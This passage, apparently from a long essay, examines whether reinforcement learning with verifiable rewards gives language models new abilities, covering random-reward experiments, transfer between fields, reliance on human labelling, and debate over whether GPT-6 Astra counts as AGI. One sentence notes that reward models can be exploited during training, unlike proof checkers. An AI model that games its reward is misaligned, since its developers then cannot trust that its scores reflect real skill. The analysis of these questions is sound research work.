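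The difference was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model could already solve or remember the easier problems, and that Minerva's physics questions were too different from the mathematics used in training.

Yue and colleagues had also checked for lucky answers by reading the reasoning for AIME problems that the base model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found at least one correct chain of thought for five of the six problems. They found the same overall pattern in programming, where passing every test by chance is very unlikely. Guessing probably exaggerated the base models' results on AIME, but it cannot explain the whole finding.

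Wen and colleagues also show how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's chains of thought are sound. Sound chains lead to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 20% of the time, so 41% of all answers are right. With many attempts, the average advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces an attempt, is

- (0.90 − 0.41) / 0.49 ≈ +1.0 for sound chains
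- (0.20 − 0.41) / 0.49 ≈ −0.4 for flawed chains.

Training therefore makes sound chains more common on average, even though the program never checks them. But the argument works only if sound chains already appear among the attempts. It explains how a model can reason correctly more often, which is compatible with Yue and colleagues' claim that the model could already produce the correct solutions before this training.

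*ProRL* (2025) is a more direct challenge. Researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for longer and on a wider range of tasks than most earlier studies had. They reported that it solved some problems that the starting model did not solve in any attempt. They suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and used too narrow a set of problems. However, according to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* also reported losses on some measures of pass@k. Longer training could therefore add some solutions while removing others.

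### Rare solutions and new ones

The 2026 studies help explain how both can happen. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) took problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested them during training. The model learned to solve some of them, including problems from a test not used in training. But as training continued, it lost the ability to solve other problems, so the gain did not show in the total score. When the researchers trained only on the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's score on difficult tests.

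This is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do, but failing 256 times does not prove that a problem was impossible for the base model. If the model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail all 256 about 77% of the time. Without any training, it would probably solve a few such problems in a second set of 256 attempts. Results like these are more convincing when researchers also retest the unchanged base model.

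*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves only rarely. A small group of attempts at such a problem often contains no correct solution, so training can settle on a wrong approach before it has rewarded the right one. Losses are small on problems that the base model almost never solved to begin with.

Standard reinforcement learning has the opposite difficulty with those problems, because it cannot reinforce a success that never occurs. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a planned sequence of problems, which can teach the model skills on problems it sometimes solves before it meets harder ones.

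*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. If errors are independent and the model cannot correct them, it will complete the solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If its accuracy on each step rises to 98%, it will succeed 36% of the time, even though it could already do every step.

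In this example, the dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. Pretraining supplied the steps, and reinforcement learning made them reliable enough to combine. The improvement is real for someone who needs the solution, but it is much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can discover a kind of reasoning absent from human text.

Evidence from models' internal representations supports the more cautious view. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) studied how models represent arithmetic errors. It found that reinforcement learning improved the models' behaviour by changing which outputs they favoured, but their internal representations of errors did not change in the same way. The study covered only arithmetic errors, so it does not establish what happens when a model learns a long proof.

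On balance, the open experiments suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing skills more reliable, which sometimes lets a model solve problems it could not realistically solve before. Most of the early studies used models with no more than 32 billion weights because larger experiments were too expensive. These studies cannot show how much a leading company gains from far more computation and a wider range of training tasks.

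### Random rewards

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems but rewarded its answers at random, so the rewards carried no information about which answers were correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the research, reports that the model's score on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, so random rewards produced almost three-quarters of that gain.

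The result depended on the model. Llama and OLMo2, two other families of open models, improved little or got worse. Even the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. There are several competing explanations.

One possible explanation is clipping, a rule that limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. If the limit on an increase is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but one at 90% can rise to 100%, an increase of just 11%. Random updates might therefore favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which helps with mathematics, so doing it more often could raise its score. Other researchers calculate that this effect is too small to explain the gains.

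Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new test without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the data for its own training runs did not overlap with Qwen's. It attributes much of the effect of clipped random rewards to a change in how varied the model's outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* also notes reports of gains in models outside the Qwen family, and considers the question open.

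*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) removed the problems as well. The researchers trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, either alone or preceded by an instruction to solve a maths problem. After 500 steps, accuracy differed sharply between the two versions, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The instruction alone could apparently prompt useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

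A higher test score after reinforcement learning therefore does not by itself show that the rewards taught the model anything. Researchers need to compare real rewards with random ones, use several families of models and test them on problems written after pretraining. R1-Zero's much larger gain on AIME is harder to explain without learning from the rewards, but the random-reward results are a good reason to be cautious about small gains from a single model.

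### The human input that remains

Each of these experiments began with a model pretrained on a huge amount of human writing. The table shows what else people supplied during the training or prompting being tested. It leaves out the design of the experiment and any labels that had already influenced an AI judge or appeared in the pretraining text.

| Experiment | Problems or requests from people | Answers, ratings or checks from people |
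|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,000 requests | 1,000 answers, mostly from public websites |
| Prompting of base models (Lin and colleagues) | Three example requests | Three handwritten answers and general instructions |
| Constitutional AI | Requests for training | Written principles and ratings of helpfulness |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Exam, competition and other problems | Reference answers and program tests |
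| Absolute Zero | None | No answers, but Python checks the model's work |
| Unsupervised elicitation | Questions with unlabelled answers | None beyond rules of consistency |
| Random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math | Mathematics problems | None |
| Random rewards on meaningless text | At most a one-line instruction | None |

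## Whether dependence on labelling counts against approaching AGI

Experiments such as R1-Zero show that a model can learn some skills with very little paid labelling, yet companies keep buying more of it. Several critics think this counts against the claim that language models are approaching AGI. In outline, they argue:

1. Language models improve mainly in fields where people have built graded practice for them.
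2. A general intelligence would learn new kinds of work without such practice.
3. The improvements are therefore not evidence that language models are approaching AGI.

This conclusion removes one reason for thinking that AGI is near, but it doesn't show that AGI is far off, because a company could find a better way for models to learn.

### Versions of the argument

Chollet described LLMs' dependence on labelling in an August 2024 conference talk, which *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* summarises and Metacast transcribes. He said that when a model gives a bad answer, contractors produce better data and the company trains the model on it. ChatGPT at first claimed that 10 kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, because it had matched the question to a well-known trick question about equal weights. Labellers fixed that case, but Chollet argued that such fixes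 cover one question at a time and often fail when someone rewords the question. He estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 people were labelling full-time.

He also proposed that a model's success depends only on how familiar a task is, regardless of its complexity. OpenAI released its first reasoning model a month later, and the claim is now much harder to defend. RLVR strengthens methods that work on thousands of problems instead of correcting single answers, and models have since solved previously unsolved problems. Familiarity may still matter a great deal, but it can't be the only factor.

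Companies buy RL environments that teach models to use a browser or build financial models in Excel. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. He describes a dinner with a biologist who had been judging whether dots on slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answers that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, that nobody will build a training process for every such task, and that people are valuable workers because they don't need one.

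Patel also treats the purchases as a sign that companies expect their models to remain poor at learning on the job. That doesn't follow, because a company that expected a far better learner in three years would still want to sell a model that is good with spreadsheets next year.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to models learning by imitation, whether they imitate labellers or people who wrote for other purposes. In a 2025 interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*), he said that a language model learns what a person did in a situation, whereas an animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts. He thinks an intelligent system needs a goal and a way to tell during ordinary life whether its actions are working.

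Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is less hostile to language models but considers reinforcement learning "terrible", according to ishankhire (2026), in *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy*. His concern is how weak the signal is. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a verdict of right or wrong provides on average

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass-or-fail verdict provides 1 bit of information on average when the model succeeds half the time and 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. The simplest form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) spreads this one verdict over every token of a long solution, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model a target at each token.

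A developer can make up for a weak signal with more attempts, but these cost money. Patel cites an estimate by Toby Ord that reinforcement learning would need about a million times as much computation to produce a gain like the step from one GPT generation to the next. Ord based this on charts of OpenAI's early reasoning models. Models have improved steadily since then, so either the estimate was too pessimistic or much of the improvement came from elsewhere.

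### Practice in one field and performance in another

If practice helped a model only with the task it practised, companies would have to pay for each skill separately. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested this by training a Llama model with 11 billion weights on two tasks and then changing a rule in each. In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to answer with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rule each time. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) started from the same model and used equal amounts of computation.

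| Change between training and test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| New card values, cards shown as pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Left and right, streets described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Left and right, streets shown as pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Red suits instead of black | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
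| Other cities instead of New York | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The rows for left and right count correct steps, not completed routes. SFT made the model worse in every case, and a score of 1.3% is about what one would expect if it kept giving compass directions. Reinforcement learning helped in every case, though the model still failed 85% of the text problems with new card values. The reinforcement learning also needed some SFT first, because the base model's answers were too long and rambling for the grader to use. These tests are all variations on tasks the model had practised, so they don't show whether practice helps with a different kind of work.

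Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied transfer between fields in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained an Alibaba base model with 14 billion weights only on mathematics. One version was trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, and another was rewarded for correct answers to the same problems. The table shows their average scores on four tests of each kind.

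| Tests | Base model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, medicine, programming, planning) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Other tasks (such as conversation and following instructions) | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% instead of 51.0%, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0%.)

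The planning test accounts for about two-thirds of the reinforcement-learning model's gain in other reasoning. The base model scored 10.7% on it and both trained versions scored over 65%, so the base model may often have failed to answer in a usable form. Excluding that test, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average for science, medicine and programming by 9.5 points, and SFT raised it by less than one. The gain in mathematics was 26 points.

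Practice in one field can therefore help in others, though much less than in the field itself. The training method also affects how much it helps, since the two versions learned from the same problems. Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 existing reasoning models. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved similarly in other fields, and models trained with reinforcement learning transferred more than those trained with SFT. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes narrowing that gap in models that process both images and text by filtering the examples used for SFT. If that works widely, poor transfer is partly due to badly chosen examples rather than imitation itself.

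These experiments don't test whether practice in one simulated workplace, such as a customer-service desk, helps a model in another, such as an accounts office, which is the kind of transfer that matters most to Patel's argument. There is little public evidence on this. Opus 5's uneven results on the Witness games suggest that practice on similar games may help with some new games and not others, but nobody outside Anthropic knows what Opus 5 practised on.

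### Judgement missing from the instructions

*Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in June 2026, reports on a skill that models had not fully learned from general training. Researchers at the hedge fund Bridgewater tested models on six small tasks, such as deciding whether a news article matters to a professional investor. Bridgewater's investors dismissed an article about Trump's claim to Greenland but wanted to see one about his threat of new tariffs on China. They made such choices easily but had trouble explaining them.

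Leading models averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. Adding instructions from the investors raised the average to the mid-70s, and the best model, which Hedge Fund Alpha identifies as GPT-5.5, reached 78.2%. The researchers then trained an open model from Alibaba on labelled examples, and it reached 84.7%. The first labels came from non-experts and were often wrong. To save the investors' time, the researchers trained a model on these labels and asked the investors to recheck only the examples where the model's answer differed from the label.

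Most of the improvement came from written instructions, which a new employee would also need. The last 6.5 points are better evidence for Patel, because Bridgewater had to build a training process for one firm's preferences. But the study did not test how well a newly hired analyst would do with the same instructions, or how many corrections the analyst would need. It also predates GPT-6 Astra, and Thinking Machines sells the training tool that Bridgewater used.

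### Why checkable fields advance fastest

Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's review of that year, which describes RLVR as a major new stage of training and gives mathematics and code puzzles as examples. These fields suit RLVR partly because of cost. Grading R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts by hand, at 10 minutes each and $50 an hour, would have cost about $44 million, but a program can do it for almost nothing. When grading is this cheap, it matters less that each verdict provides little information.

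Exact checks also allow longer training, because a proof checker such as Lean is much harder to exploit than a reward model. After training, an agent can use these checks to correct its own work, but it can't rerun a meeting to fix a mistake it made in a negotiation.

Sutton told Patel that mathematics also differs in kind from the physical world. In mathematics, a system can work out the consequences of its assumptions by computation alone. In the physical world, it can learn the consequences of most actions only by taking them or by observing someone else take them. A model can therefore attempt a million proofs in a data centre, but it would need a good simulation to manage a million construction projects there.

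Measurement may explain part of the lead. Researchers can test models more cheaply in fields where a program can grade the answers, so models may have progressed more in other fields than published scores suggest.

### School, copies and self-made practice

People need years of graded practice too. When Patel asked Sutton whether school was training data, Sutton replied that formal schooling is an exception and that squirrels learn about the world without it. Patel then cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out by reasoning alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted this but considered imitation a small addition to learning by trial and error. In a reply to Sutton quoted by ishankhire, Karpathy argues that animals do not learn everything from scratch, because evolution has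 prepared them.

These replies defeat the second premise if it means that a general intelligence needs no teaching at all. They are weaker against a more reasonable reading, that it needs little new teaching for each new job. School gives people a foundation, but they learn much of a particular job later, from colleagues' remarks and their own mistakes. In the talk on Metacast, Chollet gives the example of a person who learns to drive in the United States and then adapts to driving on the other side of the road in London.

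When a model learns a skill, every copy of it can use that skill, which is an advantage people lack. If a practice copy of a website costs $20,000 and a million people use the resulting skill, the cost is two cents per person. Patel accepts this argument for common tools such as browsers, but replies that most jobs also require skills that are specific to one company and change from day to day. Only one customer would pay for practice on a single laboratory's slides. Chollet made a related point on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024, saying that nobody can train a model in advance for everything it will encounter, because the world keeps changing.

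How much reliance on labelling matters depends on the definition of AGI, since Chollet's approach discounts skills gained through practice and OpenAI's charter doesn't. The ease of copying a trained model doesn't particularly favour labelled practice, since Sutton, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, expects people to copy agents that have learned from experience too.

A more ambitious reply is that models will create their own practice tasks and graders, as Absolute Zero did for small programming tasks. Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Sutton, told Sequoia Capital that people still have to decide which artificial data is good. For a drone that navigates by echoes, he said, experts would have to work out what it should practise before anyone could generate the data. The interviewer suggested that developers could measure which data improves a model, and pointed to self-driving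 cars that learn mostly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers built those simulations and corrected them whenever they failed to match the road. He wants the agent to learn its own simulation and correct it from experience.

The evidence on whether models can take over this work is mixed. Models already generate practice tasks for software repair, but METR's researchers reportedly found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful.

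Some people expect automated AI researchers to solve the problem. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover how to create that ability. The task may well be too hard for such a system, but lacking an ability does not in itself prevent one from building it, since the best chess programs play far better than the people who wrote them.

### Text, labels and checkable answers

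The argument from labelling often runs together three kinds of dependence, on human text, on paid labels and on answers that something can check.

The argument that dependence on humans counts against approaching AGI is weakest for human text. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the internet is finite and that relying on it will eventually hold models back. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuel, which is non-renewable but was not a dead end for civilisation. R1-Zero supports this comparison to some extent, because pretraining on text made it good enough to learn from its own correct answers. People also inherit most of what they know from others, so dependence on human text doesn't separate models from people very clearly.

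Training on text can still bias a model towards whatever is common in that text. In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that coding models kept misunderstanding a program in which he had written his own routine for coordinating eight processors, and that they tried to make him use the standard one. Those models are a year old, and newer ones may adapt better to unusual code.

The argument that dependence on paid labels counts against approaching AGI is stronger in some fields than in others. DeepSeek needed few paid labels to teach competition mathematics, because exam problems with known answers already existed. Bridgewater needed its investors' labels because no text recorded their judgement. The need for a large number of labels is a weak objection in itself, but it would be much stronger if each new field needed as many as the last.

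Dependence on checkable answers is the most serious of the three, because spending more on people doesn't always remove it. Absolute Zero trained a model without human-written problems, but it still needed Python to check the answers. No program can reliably check whether a manager handled a dispute well, and the people involved may disagree about it for years. Companies can use rubrics to train models on such work, but the models then depend on labels again. People also lack a reliable way to check this work, yet they learn something from a few experiences with unclear outcomes. If current models can't do that, they lack an ability that most definitions of AGI require.

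### Observations that would separate the views

The most useful figure would be the amount of expert labelling that each new skill needs. Suppose the first occupation takes C hours, and each later one takes a fraction r of the hours for the one before. The total for n occupations is

total = C × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

If labelling cost the same for every occupation, the total for the 923 on the US government's list would be 923C. If each occupation cost 1% less than the one before, the total would be about 100C, and the last few would need almost no labelling. Such a fall would suggest that models were learning something general from their earlier practice, while a constant cost would support Chollet and Patel.

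Labelling companies' revenue can't settle this, because it could rise in either case. The test requires the hours of labelling spent on each field and the model's performance before and after, but developers do not publish these figures. They could also leave one occupation out of post-training and test each new model on it. Rising scores on that occupation would be good evidence of transfer, if none of the post-training tasks closely resembled its work.

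Researchers could use Bridgewater's tasks to compare models directly with people. They could give a model and a newly hired analyst the same instructions, then the same corrections one at a time, and count how many corrections each needed to reach 80% accuracy, the level Bridgewater's investors require. If the analyst needed 30 and the model needed thousands, Patel would be right about what makes human workers valuable. If the numbers were similar, and the model still had the skill a month later, its dependence on labelling would be little reason to doubt that it was approaching AGI.

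## What researchers, companies and forecasters conclude

Nobody has published the labelling figures that could settle this dispute, so experts must judge from incomplete evidence. Some conclude that AGI already exists, while others doubt that present methods will ever produce it. Their conclusions are hard to compare because they often mean different things by AGI.

### The argument that AGI has arrived

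Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, Chen summed up their conclusion as "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence because people don't judge one another's intelligence by a single test. The first level is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, expert level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They argue that leading models had reached the first two levels by early 2026, and that the third cannot be a requirement because few people reach it.

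They reject other requirements in the same way. Models hallucinate, but people have false memories. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection, but it works less well for long-term memory. It implies that a model doesn't need lasting memory, because a person with amnesia still has general intelligence. Most definitions of AGI, however, compare a system with a typical or well-educated adult, who does have lasting memory.

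The best-known evidence for the lowest level is a 2025 Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in typed conversation. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes how people chatted for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then guessed which was human. They chose the model 73% of the time. The researchers, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, had instructed it to play a humanlike character. In the same study, people chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, over a real person 23% of the time, which suggests that a five-minute chat is not a very demanding test.

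Agüera y Arcas of Google has a less demanding standard for AGI. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. People who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, but he sees no such separation in language models. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, he and Peter Norvig compared the models of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now known as the first general-purpose computer even though later ones were faster and more reliable.

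The comparison has a weakness. With enough time and memory, an early general-purpose computer could run any program that a modern one can. Nobody has shown anything similar for language models, and more time would not have let GPT-4 solve the problems that GPT-6 Astra solves.

### Objections from researchers

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues confuse good performance on particular tasks with intelligence. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that recent writers have weakened the term by defining it through benchmarks or economic value. The history is less clear than that, because the earliest known definition, Mark Gubrud's from 1997, was already about replacing people in industrial and military operations.

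They also describe the models as "increasingly sophisticated approximations of intelligence". That description counts against the models only if someone shows what an approximation cannot do. Their point about reliability in unfamiliar situations is stronger, because researchers can test it, and models still do worse when they have to be right every time.

The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", argues that they learn the form of language without its meaning. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages between two people on separate islands. The octopus can keep up small talk, but when one islander meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help because it knows only the words for bears and sticks. Today's models can handle many practical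 requests like this one, partly because people have written so much about such things and partly because developers also train models on images and tool use. Bender can answer that a useful reply doesn't prove understanding, but that argument doesn't apply to definitions of AGI based on performance.

Melanie Mitchell, who worked on the ConceptARC study with Beger, argued in *Science* in 2024 that AI researchers tend to think of intelligence as the efficient pursuit of a goal. Researchers who study people and animals are more likely to see it as a collection of abilities adapted to a particular body and way of life. On that view, even human intelligence is not fully general, and a long list of test scores may leave out what connects those abilities. Mitchell expects long-term research on intelligence, rather than public debate, to settle what AGI means.

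Yann LeCun thinks text contains too little information about the physical world. He argues that an intelligent system needs a world model, which lets it predict the consequences of its actions and plan. Models from 2025 failed to apply Newton's law to new examples, which supports his concern. Astra learned unfamiliar games, which counts against it, at least for simple worlds. LeCun left Meta in 2025 and founded a company to build world models, so he too has a commercial interest in the answer.

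Two of the researchers who promoted the idea of AGI before companies took it up also think current models fall short. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, and would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do. That standard is well above human level, so a system could fail it and still be AGI under most definitions. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, said it only did things he could do himself, but faster. Most definitions require roughly what a capable person can do. His complaint that the system lacks a creative spark is more serious, though Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis two months later is some evidence that models can be creative in mathematics.

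### Company claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" when Astra launched on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science. OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim to have reached AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Earlier in 2026, Brockman had said he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected AGI to remain uneven but to manage almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

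Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution on the same day. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Huang's post credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips.

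Huang had already said in March that "we've achieved AGI". Jacobs (2026) explains in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* that Huang was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had defined AGI as a system that could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang pointed out that Fridman had not said the company must last. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. A system that made an app briefly worth a billion dollars would meet the definition as Huang read it, but might still be unable to do an ordinary office job for a year.

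Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and called the claim "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' as OpenAI unveils GPT 6 Astra* (2026). Nvidia sells more chips, and OpenAI attracts more customers and investors, if people believe that AGI has arrived. These interests are a good reason to give the companies' statements little weight beyond the evidence offered for them, though they don't make the statements false. Demis Hassabis also has models to sell, but he said in February that AGI was still years away.

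Whether Astra looks like a turning point depends on the test. Its ARC-AGI-3 score was a large advance even on the Standard harness. But Live Science reports that Astra scored the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Artificial Analysis' combined index and fell in the rankings on a test of workplace tasks. OpenAI also changed some of its published figures around the launch, cutting the stated hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0% and then changing it back. Two Stanford researchers suspected that the company had rerun tests under slightly different conditions to get the highest scores.

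### Astra and the proposed tests of AGI

A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, and no direct results for Astra on several of the proposed abilities. It relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it. The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't count as Astra's achievement, because a different model found it.

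The comparison also included ten tasks from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In December 2024, they agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. They left out physical tasks and grouped the rest by difficulty.

| Intended level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
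| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert published proofs into a form that software can check |

A system that managed all six of the easier tasks would still need two from the last row to pass, which hardly any human could do. A model could therefore fail this test and still match a well-educated adult, so passing would be much more informative than failing.

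According to the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote when Astra came out that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten tasks. Within days he conceded that Astra met one or two. The most plausible are the video games and the conversion of proofs, but the evidence for each is incomplete. The ARC-AGI-3 games are much simpler than most commercial ones. For proofs, the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and outside mathematicians found that Astra's Lean code for Navier–Stokes did not match the written proof. The Riemann proof might qualify as a great discovery, but that task allows little or no human involvement, and Alpöge guided Claude's work.

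A panel of judges will decide the bet after the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he does. If p is the probability that AI passes, the stakes balance when

2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p),

which gives a p of about 91%. Brundage therefore accepted terms that would suit only someone who was very confident.

### Surveys of experts

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a report published in March 2025, and 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about method, so someone who expected a new invention to produce AGI by 2035 could have given the same answer as someone who never expected AGI. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also ambiguous. The first reasoning models were only months old, and some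 respondents may have been thinking mainly of larger pretraining runs.

The research group AI Impacts has shown how much wording can affect such answers. In late 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead, the year was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. The forecast for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. These answers are too old to show what experts think now, but they are a good reason not to take any single date literally.

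The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its own panel in April and May 2026, before Astra's release. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates are easy to misread because the institute's definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. OpenAI's charter requires only "most economically valuable work", so a system could meet OpenAI's definition decades before it met the institute's.

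The second is that both dates assume AGI will arrive before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI existed. For someone who held both median views, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

That person would put the chance of AGI by the end of 2050 below 50%. The forecast is also partly about what other experts will say, and the response to Astra suggests that they may disagree even when looking at the same results.

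### The record of earlier forecasts

Forecasters have often predicted general intelligence too early. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* judges mostly false. The same review lists a failed forecast that gave a 60% chance of one of OpenAI's o-series models solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. OpenAI announced its proof for one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in 2026, but the model was not from the o-series.

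Some sceptical forecasts have also held up. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of his ten tasks by the end of 2025, and by his own account none had solved any.

Recent forecasts about particular tests have instead underestimated progress. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions its author made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast for time horizons on software tasks already looked too low. The author later thought a second prediction had failed, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but on closer inspection this was less clear. The superforecasters who gave only a 10% chance of another solution to a Millennium problem by the end of 2026 also underestimated progress.

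The overconfident forecasts were mostly about general ability, while the overcautious ones were about tasks with clear grading. Experts who were surprised by the mathematical results should probably expect AGI somewhat sooner than they did before. How much sooner depends on whether progress in mathematics carries over to work that no program can check, and a good record of predicting benchmark scores doesn't help much in judging this.
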